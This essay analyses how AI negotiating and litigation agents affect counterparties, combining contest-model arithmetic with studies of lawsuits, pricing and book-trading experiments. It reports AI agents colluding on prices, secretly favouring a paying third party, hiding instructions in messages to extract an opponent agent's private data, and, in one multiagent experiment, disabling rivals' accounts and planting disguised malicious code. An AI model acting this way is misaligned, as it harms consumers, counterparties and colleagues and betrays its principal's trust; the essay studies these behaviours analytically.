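Bidders who meet repeatedly may do better by not competing hard. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents were told to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of cooperation, and could communicate only through their prices. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions pushed prices even higher.

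To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that reasoning about retaliation was part of the cause. The results also held for a more capable model, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in first-price auctions. Bidders who avoid competing keep their bids low, so the seller receives less. All the bidders can gain together, unlike when one bidder outsmarts another.

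When sellers collude, buyers pay. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in markets where both buyers and sellers make offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure sometimes kept coordinating prices anyway.

Prices can also move in one side's favour when everyone uses the same kind of agent. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated households selling electricity to each other. When language models bid for every household, the price rose to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 15 cents in the theoretical equilibrium and about 16.5 cents with a simpler learning program. The amount traded didn't fall, so the higher price was a transfer from buyers to sellers. The buyers' agents kept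 accepting worse deals because a small gain was better than no trade.

Such markets can also waste value. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic market experiments with AI agents in place of people. Prices approached the competitive level more slowly than in human markets, or never reached it, and goods were less likely to end up with whoever valued them most. Trading decisions differed considerably between model families and between buyers and sellers.

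## What does a better agent change in a lawsuit, and what if both sides have one?

Both sides in a lawsuit pay for the work they put in, whoever wins, so their combined spending can use up much of what they are fighting over. In most auctions, by contrast, a losing bidder pays nothing.

Suppose a builder sues a café owner for $90,000 he says she owes him for a renovation. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model of such contests that has become standard. In its simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the builder spends $30,000 and the café owner spends $10,000 on equally good agents, his chance of winning is three in four.

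### The arithmetic of a contest

With a better agent, each dollar buys more effective effort. Say the builder spends x and each of his dollars counts a times, while the owner spends y and each of hers counts b times. Then

builder's chance of winning = ax / (ax + by)

His expected gain is this chance times $90,000, minus x. He should keep spending until one more dollar raises his expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when

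90,000 × aby / (ax + by)² = 1

The owner's condition is the same, except that x replaces y on top:

90,000 × abx / (ax + by)² = 1

Both can be true only if x = y. So the two sides spend the same amount, even if one of them has a much better agent, and putting x in place of y gives

spending by each side = 90,000 × ab / (a + b)²

With equal agents, each side spends a quarter of the prize, or $22,500, and wins half the time. The next table adds the case where the builder has the better agent. The last two columns show what each side has left, on average, after paying for the lawsuit.

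| Builder's agent | Each side spends | Builder wins | Left for builder | Left for owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the owner's | $22,500 | 50% | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Twice as effective | $20,000 | 67% | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Four times as effective | $14,400 | 80% | $57,600 | $3,600 |

With an agent that is twice as effective, the builder gains $17,500 and the owner loses $12,500. Together they are $5,000 better off because each side spends $2,500 less. Both spend less because an extra dollar does less to change the odds when the sides are unevenly matched.

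If she buys the better agent too, each side goes back to spending $22,500 and winning half the time, but has also paid for the upgrade. Upgrading is worth $17,500 to a side whose opponent hasn't upgraded and $12,500 to one whose opponent has. Any price below $12,500 therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to upgrade whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

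Better agents also don't make the lawsuit cheaper in this model. The two sides still spend $45,000 between them, but they now produce twice as much argument for a judge to read.

This assumes that extra effort always keeps helping. A real case may have only so many motions worth filing and documents worth checking. If both sides were already doing all of that work, better agents would let them do it for less, and upgrading both agents could save them money.

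### Settlement, merit and the decision to sue

In the model, the builder and the owner fight to the end, though they have good reason to settle. With equal agents, the builder expects to gain $22,500 from the lawsuit, and the owner, who had the $90,000 to begin with, expects to lose $67,500. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off than fighting, and the midpoint is $45,000. If the builder has the better agent, the range is $40,000 to $80,000, with a midpoint of $60,000. The owner then pays $15,000 more even though the agents never fight the case, and that extra payment is purely a transfer, as with the price of Hannah's car.

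The formula also leaves out who is right. Merit can be included by letting the evidence change how much each dollar counts. If the evidence makes each of the owner's dollars count double, she wins two times in three when the builder's agent is as good as hers. If he switches to an agent that is twice as effective, the odds return to even, because the upgrade cancels out the evidence in her favor. But if he is in the right and her lawyer had been cancelling out the evidence in his favor, the same upgrade makes the result more accurate.

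Finally, the café owner never chose to take part. A car seller can refuse a bad offer and keep the car, but a defendant who ignores a lawsuit usually loses the case. Suppose suing would also cost the builder $30,000 in missed work. With the standard agent he would lose $7,500 by suing, so he wouldn't sue. With the better agent he would gain $10,000, so he sues. Because she wouldn't have been sued without his upgrade, it costs her $80,000 instead of $12,500.

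### What happened when both sides hired lawyers

We can check whether real disputes work like this by looking at human lawyers. Police officers and firefighters in New Jersey can't strike, so from 1978 their pay disputes went to final-offer arbitration. The employer and the union each proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2012) covers 896 of these cases from 1978 to 1995 and records whether each side had hired an outside expert, usually a lawyer.

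*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) reports similar figures from other researchers alongside the New Jersey results. In the table, "this side" is the employer in the first row, the union in the second, the plaintiff in the third and the mother in the fourth.

| Dispute and outcome | Neither has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the other side | Both |
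|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay disputes: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissed workers' grievances: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Money claims in Pittsburgh: share of claim awarded | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Custody cases in California: mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

Ashenfelter and Dahl found that in New Jersey, having an agent raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points, after controlling for the year and the size of the municipality. The gain was about the same whether or not the other side had one. The contest model gives roughly this result if an agent makes each dollar count as three. But when both sides had an agent, the employer won 45% of the time, not statistically different from the 41% when neither did.

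In the mid-1980s, a case still cost the union around $5,000 in legal fees and the employer up to $15,000. A permanent 1% rise for one police officer was worth $2,000 to $3,000, so an agent could pay for itself in a dispute over five to ten officers. Both sides had agents in 31% of cases in 1978 and in 82% by the end of the period. Employers had mostly been slower to hire agents, and an employer that had lost to a union with an agent was more likely to bring its own the next time.

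Ashenfelter and Dahl acknowledge that these comparisons could overstate the effect of agents, because a side with a strong case may be more willing to pay for one. But they found much the same benefit for employers when they looked only at cases where the union had hired Mr. Loccke, a particularly experienced agent who handled about a quarter of all the cases. The win rate also doesn't measure the whole outcome, since each side can change the pay rise it proposes once it has an agent.

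The custody figures are even harder to interpret. Nearly all the mothers in that study wanted custody, but some fathers may not have, and the fathers who did were probably more likely to hire a lawyer.

The Pittsburgh row shows how much the price of help matters. A plaintiff's lawyer there might take a third of the award. If the defendant has no lawyer, hiring one raises the plaintiff's award from 60% of the claim to 82%, but the plaintiff keeps only 55% after the fee, slightly less than without a lawyer. If the defendant does have a lawyer, the plaintiff keeps 43% with a lawyer and 24% without. An AI agent that won as much and cost a few dollars would be worth using in both situations. Cheap agents therefore reduce the money both sides waste on fees, but they also remove a reason to go without help.

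Lawyers may do some good besides helping their clients win. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that in the first six years of New Jersey's arbitration system, the two sides' proposals were 0.6 percentage points closer when the employer had a lawyer, perhaps because lawyers talked employers out of unrealistic offers. The effect later disappeared.

### Better and worse lawyers

Choosing between two tiers of agent is more like choosing between two lawyers than choosing whether to have one. Philadelphia randomly assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer, and its courts appointed private lawyers for the rest, which allowed an unusually clean comparison. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that, compared with the appointed private lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%,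 their chance of a life sentence by 62%, and their expected time in prison by 24%.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that defendants with better cases picked better lawyers. It doesn't separate capability from effort, since the two groups of lawyers may also have had different amounts of time and support. Still, the result shows that a defendant's lawyer can greatly affect the outcome, even when every defendant has one.

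A party's own experience can also matter, apart from its lawyer. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that parties who go to court often, such as insurers, have advantages over people with a single case. They learn how the system works, and they can settle cases that might produce an unfavourable rule while fighting those that might produce a good one. Consistent with the point about learning, New Jersey employers with at least four earlier arbitration cases were 20 percentage points more likely to hire an agent than those with none.

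An AI agent could give a first-time litigant some of that general knowledge. But an insurer can give its own agent the records of every similar claim it has handled.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Most evidence on AI in litigation concerns people who represent themselves in American federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with at least one self-represented party stayed around 11% from 2005 to 2022, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a later count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

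Nearly all the growth in self-represented litigation came from plaintiffs. They brought 39,167 cases without a lawyer in 2025, about twice as many as before, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. Cases with lawyers on both sides didn't decline, so many of the new plaintiffs may be people who would not otherwise have sued. Without AI, the people they sued might not have faced a lawsuit, as with the builder who sues only if he has the better agent.

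People disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to other possible causes, including growing household debt and federal agencies that have stopped enforcing consumer and civil rights law. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes an expert at the National Center for State Courts who says nobody has proved that AI caused the extra filings. He notes that filings by self-represented people also rose around the Great Recession. But that increase was only about 13% over six years, so a weak economy could explain the current rise by itself only if its effect were far larger this time.

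In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) compared prisoners with other litigants in the same 89 court districts. Prisoners face the same judges and local rules but presumably have much less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among litigants outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. It rose most where a plaintiff has to write a long complaint, as in civil rights cases. In California's small claims courts, where a one-page form is enough and lawyers aren't allowed to appear, filings didn't rise.

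That pattern fits cheaper drafting better than hardship alone. But the comparison can't rule out causes that affect only people outside prison, such as consumer debt. Around 90% of prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. The difference remains, though, on a scale that adjusts for this. The three researchers work for micro1, which produces tests of legal AI.

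### Do the complaints succeed?

Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

AI doesn't seem to have changed outcomes much. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) searched complaints for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that chatbots favour. Among complaints not written on a court form, those with strong signs of AI cited more law. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of these cases, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in cases with strong signs of AI and 8.4% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

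The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse. People with weaker claims may rely on AI more, and 79% of the flagged complaints came from first-time filers, compared with 70% of the others. The figures also cover only cases that had already ended, and weak cases tend to end quickly.

Shah and Levy found that outcomes across all self-represented cases were fairly stable. Among cases resolved within 180 days, dismissals went from about 60% to 63%, settlements from 20% to 23% and losses from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law reads the drop in losses as a possible sign that self-represented people are doing better. Even if their chances haven't improved, the growth in cases has more than doubled the number of settlements, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of those payments go to people who were owed money and could not have claimed it before.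 Others may go to people with weak claims because settling was cheaper for the defendant than fighting the case.

The agents also still make serious mistakes. In an October 2026 evaluation cited by Zhang, Esposito and Yang, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of complex legal work. In a separate run, a different model met about 83% of the individual requirements on average, so many failures were probably partial. That may be good enough for a first draft that a lawyer checks, but a plaintiff without a lawyer may lose her case over one requirement her agent missed.

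These studies show what happens when litigants get any help from an AI agent. None compares litigants who have strong agents with litigants who have weak ones, so the difference between two paid tiers of agent in court remains unmeasured.

### Who deals with the extra filings?

If drafting gets cheaper for both sides, the contest model predicts that they will write more instead of spending less. Court records fit this prediction. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which include filings, replies, hearings and judges' orders, in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average had risen from 16.9 to 23.3 in cases with a self-represented party and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where everyone had a lawyer.

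Shah and Levy warn of an "arms race between private litigants", in which each case takes more of a judge's time but no more disputes get resolved. They suggest that plaintiffs with lawyers may already be writing more in response to the growth in self-represented cases. That is hard to infer from these figures, because in cases where everyone has a lawyer, there is no self-represented opponent to respond to. A simpler explanation is that lawyers use AI too. The counts also don't show how many of the extra entries came from each side or from the judge.

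Total spending on legal help hasn't fallen either. According to Zhang, Esposito and Yang, American households spent 12.1% more on legal services in 2025 than the 2010–2019 trend predicted. Spending was already 8.9% above that trend in 2022, so most of the increase came before chatbots. The largest law firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025, while their billed hours barely changed. Evidently, cheaper expertise for one side of a dispute doesn't necessarily make lawyers cheaper for the other.

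Opponents bear much of the cost. O'Neal, writing for the legal site FindLaw, cites a *New York Times* report that judges and opposing lawyers are struggling with the volume of filings. Suppose someone sues the café owner over a claim with no merit. The plaintiff spends a dollar or two on an AI agent to draft the complaint and $405 to file it in federal court. If a lawyer would charge the owner $5,000 to get the case dismissed, she would save $1,000 by settling for $4,000.

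An agent could also raise her costs deliberately. *LegalSim* (2025), a simulation of litigation, includes a tactic of repeatedly requesting documents to increase the opponent's expenses while making settlement offers to add pressure. Someone who uses such tactics can profit from a better agent without becoming better at persuading a judge.

So far, cases haven't taken longer to resolve. If they do, other litigants will wait longer for a hearing because of disputes they have no part in. Congress sets the number of judges, so courts can't easily add more to keep up.

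### When a customer's agent calls the company

Agents can cause a similar escalation in disputes too small for a court. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a customer describes how Meta's Muse agent found a cheaper plan from his own internet provider, then offered to phone the company and ask for the team that tries to stop customers from leaving.

Companies often reserve discounts for people who complain or threaten to leave, and most customers don't bother. Suppose an internet provider has 1,000 customers and charges $60 a month. A hundred of them call and get $15 off, so the company collects $58,500 a month. Then agents start making the calls, and the company raises its standard price enough to keep its revenue the same.

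| Customers who get the discount | Standard price | Price with discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $60.00 | $45.00 |
| 500 | $66.00 | $51.00 |
| 1,000 | $73.50 | $58.50 |

When half the customers have agents, the other half, who never negotiated, pay $6 more than before. Once every customer has an agent, nobody pays the standard price. Customers who never used to call then save $1.50 a month, while those who used to call pay $13.50 more than they did.

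Competition might stop the company from raising its standard price, and then the company would bear the loss. Customers also gain the time they would have spent on hold. But that hold time had helped the company work out who cared enough about the price to leave. Once agents can wait on hold for everyone, the company learns much less from a call, as happened with written proposals on Freelancer.com.

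The company then has a reason to buy a better agent of its own. The Business Times notes that retailers in the United States already use AI to find out which customers will stay at a given price. If customers' agents get better at sounding ready to leave and companies' agents get better at spotting a bluff, both sides may pay for upgrades that don't change the average bill.

### When outsiders gain from a lawsuit

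So far, we have treated the $90,000 only as a prize to divide between the litigants. But society also runs courts because correct judgments give other people a reason to keep their promises.

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps $1,000 deposits and has to pay back double whenever a tenant sues and wins. If one tenant in ten does so, keeping a deposit costs him $200 on average, so he profits. If agents help more than half of his tenants to sue and win, keeping a deposit costs him more than $1,000 on average, and he is better off returning it. Future tenants then get their deposits back without suing, even if they have no agent. Someone who looked only at the lawsuits would see a transfer from the landlord to the tenants who sued and would miss most of the benefit.

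An agent can also correct an error in a single case. According to Georgetown Law, companies that buy debts file claims in bulk, often hoping to win because the debtor never answers. An agent that helps someone answer a mistaken claim costs the company money it had no right to. The growth in federal cases came from plaintiffs, so it isn't evidence of this kind of help. But state courts hear most everyday disputes, so the help could still be substantial there.

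Cohen-Sasson adds that people may value being heard by a court even if they lose.

Unequal representation can also harm people outside the dispute, such as the child in a custody case. When only the father had a lawyer, the share of mothers who got custody was 26 percentage points lower than when neither parent had one. If lawyers caused even part of that difference, some children went to live with a different parent because of who could pay for a lawyer rather than what was best for the child.

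Court decisions can also affect people outside the case by setting precedents. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) models lower courts as learners that generalise from a high court's past decisions. A litigant who knows how they generalise can influence how they decide other people's disputes by choosing which cases to bring. This might improve the law or bend it towards the litigant's interests. A capable agent could help a company with hundreds of disputes find the few worth taking to judgment, while a tenant with the same agent has only her own case to bring.

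## Does the harm come from the agent's capability or from its loyalty?

Nearly all the agents in these examples and experiments were trying to help their principals. These cases are enough to test step 3 of the argument, that a stronger agent takes value from the other side even when every tier is equally loyal. Testing step 4, the conclusion that third parties should worry about capability rather than loyalty, also requires some disloyal agents.

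Suppose Hannah's agent secretly favours the seller of the car, perhaps because the listing site pays the agent's vendor a commission on the price. The agent never goes above her limit of $10,000, because she would notice. A standard agent hints to the seller that she is keen, and she pays $9,300. A stronger agent also shows her only the most expensive comparable sales and persuades her that $9,600 is a bargain. These two prices are invented. The loyal agents get the same prices as in the earlier example.

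| | Loyal to Hannah | Secretly favours the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Price $9,000. Hannah gains $1,000, the seller $1,000 | Price $9,300. Hannah gains $700, the seller $1,300 |
| Stronger agent | Price $8,700. Hannah gains $1,300, the seller $700 | Price $9,600. Hannah gains $400, the seller $1,600 |

The surplus is $2,000 in all four cells, so every difference between them is a transfer. Compared with the loyal standard agent, the disloyal standard agent leaves Hannah $300 worse off, the disloyal strong agent leaves her $600 worse off, and the loyal strong agent leaves the seller $300 worse off.

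A stronger agent harms whichever side it is working against. Step 3 holds in the loyal column, where the upgrade takes $300 from the seller. In the other column, the same upgrade gives the seller $300 more, so Hannah has paid for a better agent to work against her.

A simple formula produces all four prices:

price = 9,150 − loyalty × strength

Loyalty is 1 for an agent that works for Hannah, −1 for one that works for the seller, and 0 for one that only passes messages between them. Strength is how far the agent can push the price, which is $150 for the standard agent and $450 for the stronger one. If loyalty is 0, the price is $9,150 whichever agent she uses, so the agent's strength affects the seller only if the agent takes a side.

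There is no single way to divide the harm between capability and loyalty, because the two factors multiply. Suppose Hannah replaces a disloyal standard agent with a loyal strong one, and the price falls from $9,300 to $8,700. If she fixes the loyalty first, that saves her $300 and the upgrade saves another $300. If she upgrades first, the price rises to $9,600, and fixing the loyalty then saves her $900. She saves $600 in total either way, but the upgrade accounts for half of that saving in the first case and a $300 loss in the second.

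Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from step 3. If all the agents on sale are equally loyal, differences in capability explain why one takes more from a counterparty than another. By the same reasoning, differences in loyalty would explain it if the agents were all equally capable.

### When disloyalty hurts outsiders

Another assumption in step 4 is that disloyalty harms only the principal. That is sometimes true, and the other side may even benefit. In Project Deal, a participant named Mikaela told her agent it could buy itself one gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. She had given permission, so this wasn't disloyal. If she hadn't, she would have lost $3, but the colleague selling the balls would still have made a sale.

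But a disloyal agent can also change whom its principal deals with. Say a dealer has a car just like the private seller's and won't accept less than $9,000. Hannah's loyal standard agent would buy the private seller's car for $9,000, and she and the seller would each gain $1,000. Now suppose the dealer pays the vendor for referrals, so the disloyal agent never shows Hannah the private listing. She buys the dealer's car for $9,400.

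Hannah's gain falls from $1,000 to $600. The private seller loses his entire $1,000 gain, while the dealer and the vendor share $400. The total gain falls by half, from $2,000 to $1,000, because the car came from the seller who was less willing to part with it. The private seller, who may never find out that Hannah was looking for a car, loses more than she does and more than he would have lost to her loyal strong agent.

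A stronger disloyal agent could do this to more sellers, since it would be better at explaining away any cheaper listing Hannah found. So people who sell to the public have their own reason to care whether buyers' agents are loyal, especially if the agents' vendors earn money from advertisers.

### Trading books in six offices

Experiments could settle how much each factor matters in practice. The closest attempt is Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to exchange for another to read over the summer. The French technology site Clubic and the Swedish business site Realtid (*AI ska förhandla din lön*) both report 201 participants.

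Each person had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent then negotiated trades for them with the other people's agents. Participants also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

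Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, half the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half were also told to help make sure everyone got a book. The cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a book they had ranked lower. Even so, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those running on Haiku. Realtid reports the same 0.02 difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes the model's effect as six times as large.

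These scores measure success by Claude's own ranking of the books for each person. If that ranking is right for 61% of pairs, then out of 100 trades for a book Claude ranks higher, the person prefers the new book in 61 and the old one in 39, a net improvement in only 22. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Claude is probably more reliable about books that are far apart in its ranking, but an improvement of 0.12 in the score could still considerably overstate the benefit to the person. The 0.02 would be overstated by the same proportion, so this doesn't change which of the two mattered more.

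The score also doesn't show whether Opus's average advantage of 0.12 over Haiku came from finding trades that helped both people or from getting things the other person also wanted. If one person wants a thriller, another wants a cookbook, and each has the wrong one, a better agent can find the swap and both gain. But if both want the thriller, whichever agent gets it leaves the other person with the cookbook.

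Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. If so, a better trader could add little to the total value, and more of its advantage probably came from getting books that other people also wanted. But Haiku agents may have traded badly enough to miss swaps that would have suited both sides, in which case replacing them with better ones would also raise the total.

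Judging the instructions also requires looking at the other traders' outcomes. When a cooperative agent accepts a lower-ranked book, someone else may get the book they wanted. A loss of 0.02 for the principal could be worthwhile, but only if other people gained more than that.

### Does "ruthless" measure loyalty?

Project Swap compares one change of model with one change of instructions, so it doesn't show that capability in general matters six times as much as loyalty.

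Both kinds of agent were on their principal's side, whereas Hannah's disloyal agent secretly worked for the other trader. The cooperative ones also gave some weight to other people, which makes them slightly less loyal if loyalty means putting the principal first. In the car formula, the instructions might have moved loyalty from 1 to 0.9, while the table compares 1 with −1. Switching from Haiku, the cheapest of Anthropic's models, to Opus, one of its strongest, was a much bigger change.

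An instruction also changes an agent's loyalty only as far as the model follows it. An agent whose vendor trained it to be considerate may not become ruthless when told to. The cooperative agents were more willing to take a worse book, which shows that the instructions had some effect on behaviour, but not that the ruthless agents did everything they could for their principals.

Project Deal likewise found no significant effect of aggressive instructions. But *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found that the instructions people write for their agents do change the results.

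These findings needn't conflict, since an instruction can contain several things. "Be ruthless" sets an attitude, "Don't pay more than $8,500" sets a limit, and "I can wait until March" affects how long the agent holds out. In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience written into the instructions affected the split more than the choice of model did. An equally loyal agent could follow any of these instructions, so the differences between them aren't differences in loyalty. People who write their own instructions will also differ in how clearly they explain what they want, whereas Anthropic's two instructions in Project Swap differed mainly in attitude.

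An agent's knowledge of its principal is separate from both its capability and its loyalty. If someone goes home with a book they hate because the five-minute chat never covered historical fiction, the agent may still have been capable and loyal. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need to be tested on whether they have understood their client.

The strongest evidence that an agent's conduct can matter a lot comes from the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, where every agent used the same model. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed the other side's agent to reveal private information. Its opponents lost because its creator was willing to use a trick that most of the other creators didn't use or hadn't thought of. An honest version of the agent would have been just as capable but safer for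 its opponents to face.

A proper test would record everyone's outcome when agents built on the same two models work for their principal, favour neither side, or secretly favour the counterparty. If the effects of capability and loyalty multiply, changing the agent's side should make a bigger difference with the stronger model. Project Swap could provide a small version of this test by comparing how much ruthless instructions helped Opus agents and Haiku agents.

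### Three agents with conflicting orders

An agent's capability and how it treats others can also vary separately, as another Anthropic experiment shows. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same model access to a shared machine and watched them for four hours. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others.

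All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the rival program, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Each agent was carrying out its own instructions, and the other agents were interfering.

The harm doesn't seem to come from capability alone. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models, ended 98% of its 120 runs in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. But the more capable models often locked out the other agents before reaching a truce. Anthropic notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

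So a stronger agent could do more damage, but Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop. The comparison doesn't isolate capability, because newer models also differ in their training. Anthropic suspects that some models settle partly because they consider what the others are trying to do. If that's right, the ability that lets an agent work out a seller's lowest price could also help it recognise an honest misunderstanding.

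The truces also show that loyalty isn't the same as following an instruction to the letter. Whoever asked for the program in a new language presumably didn't want their agent to attack a colleague's, so an agent that stopped and asked for help probably served them better than one that won the fight. Similarly, if Hannah buys the car from a neighbour, she may care about staying on speaking terms as well as about the price. In such cases, considerate behaviour can be part of loyalty.

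But in many disputes the principal would be happy to win at the other side's expense. A buyer who will never see the seller again, for example, can have an agent that understands her perfectly, serves her faithfully, and takes an extra $300 from him.

### What does an agent owe the other side?

AI companies limit what their agents may do to people the agents don't represent. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. Claude should also basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including by using technically true statements to create a false impression.

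OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose for its models. In the versions published during 2025, the default rule against lying is mainly about misleading the user, and the rules against helping to cause harm do more to protect outsiders. Messages from outsiders count as information, not instructions, so a seller can't simply tell Hannah's agent to pay more. Both companies recommend civility towards other AI agents and caution if those agents turn out to be hostile.

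Suppose Hannah's agent falsely tells the seller that she can't go above $9,000. In the earlier example, a bluff like this lowered the price to $8,500, which cost the seller $500. A Claude agent that did this would clearly break Anthropic's rules. It is less clear that an agent doing the same would break OpenAI's rules, because the seller isn't the user.

Lawyers have more freedom here than Claude does. The American Bar Association's model rules prohibit a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to anyone. But under the official commentary, a party's estimate of a price, or of what they would accept as a settlement, ordinarily doesn't count as one. A lawyer could therefore often make the bluff without breaking the rule.

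A ban on lying would save the seller that $500. It wouldn't stop the stronger agent from researching comparable sales, making a bold first offer, choosing a good moment to ask for a discount, or refusing to reveal Hannah's limit. If these honest methods get her 65% of the surplus, the seller still loses $300. The agent has no duty to tell him that he is selling too cheaply.

Even so, a ban on lying could reduce the advantage of having a stronger agent, because weaker agents are easier to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a Claude agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the agent. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If agents were free to lie in negotiations, people with weaker agents would probably lose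 the most.

A stricter rule could require the agent to care about the outcome as well as the methods, which would lower its loyalty in the car formula. If the stronger agent's loyalty to Hannah were 0.5 instead of 1, the price would be $8,925, and the upgrade would cost the seller $75 instead of $300. Hannah would save that $75, which is still far more than an hour of a better model costs. If she knew about the rule and accepted it, the agent wouldn't be secretly disloyal, unlike the one in the earlier example. She might still prefer a tougher agent.

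In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms about this balance. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes. Anthropic is working on what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It declined to comment on the report.

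"Honouring fair outcomes" could mean winning only by acceptable methods, or leaving the other side with a reasonable share. Lawyers have a professional duty to do the first, but much less of a duty to do the second. A client whose lawyer held back out of sympathy for the other side would have grounds for complaint. Holding AI agents to lawyers' standards could therefore leave most of the stronger agent's advantage in place.

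*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) offers a way to study an agent's relationship with its own principal, including how often it should ask for guidance. It adds a simulated user to a negotiation. The user can give guidance at the start, answer the agent's questions during the negotiation, and approve or reject the final deal. Requiring the user's approval could catch some disloyalty, such as an agent agreeing to pay $9,600 for a car that she has seen advertised for less. It doesn't protect the seller, because she has no reason to reject a price for being too low.

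The *Financial Times* report also describes a digitally signed document that confirms what the user wants and which rules the agent must follow. Clubic compares it to a mandate in French law, under which an agent can do only what the principal has authorised. This mainly protects Hannah from an agent that exceeds its instructions. It would also help the seller if it showed him that the agent had the authority to buy, or if it included rules about how to treat him that he could hold Hannah to.

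### One vendor on both sides

Anthropic supplied the agents for both sides in Project Deal and Project Swap. The same could easily happen when Hannah buys a car, since a few companies provide most of the leading models.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, human lawyers generally can't represent two clients whose interests directly conflict unless both give informed consent. Even with consent, they can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit. The restriction usually extends to other lawyers in the same firm. It protects the lawyer's loyalty to each client and keeps each client's secrets from the other.

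Two copies of Claude in separate conversations don't automatically share what their users have told them, so in some ways they are more separate than two lawyers in the same office. But the same vendor decides how both behave. If it trains its models to open boldly when selling and concede politely when buying, sellers will do better whenever both sides rely on the defaults, even if each agent is trying its best for its principal. Something similar happened in the simulated electricity market, where prices rose in the sellers' favour when language models bid for every household.

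The vendor's income creates a conflict too. Hannah saves $300 by upgrading, and the seller then has a reason to upgrade to win it back. If both use the same vendor, it sells two upgrades, and the price of the car may end up where it started. The vendor benefits from the disadvantage that its first sale created. But the seller has to notice that he is losing, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to.

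Agents from one vendor may also behave too much alike. When Anthropic had Claude agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, leaving them all worse off. In another experiment, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they couldn't communicate directly, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

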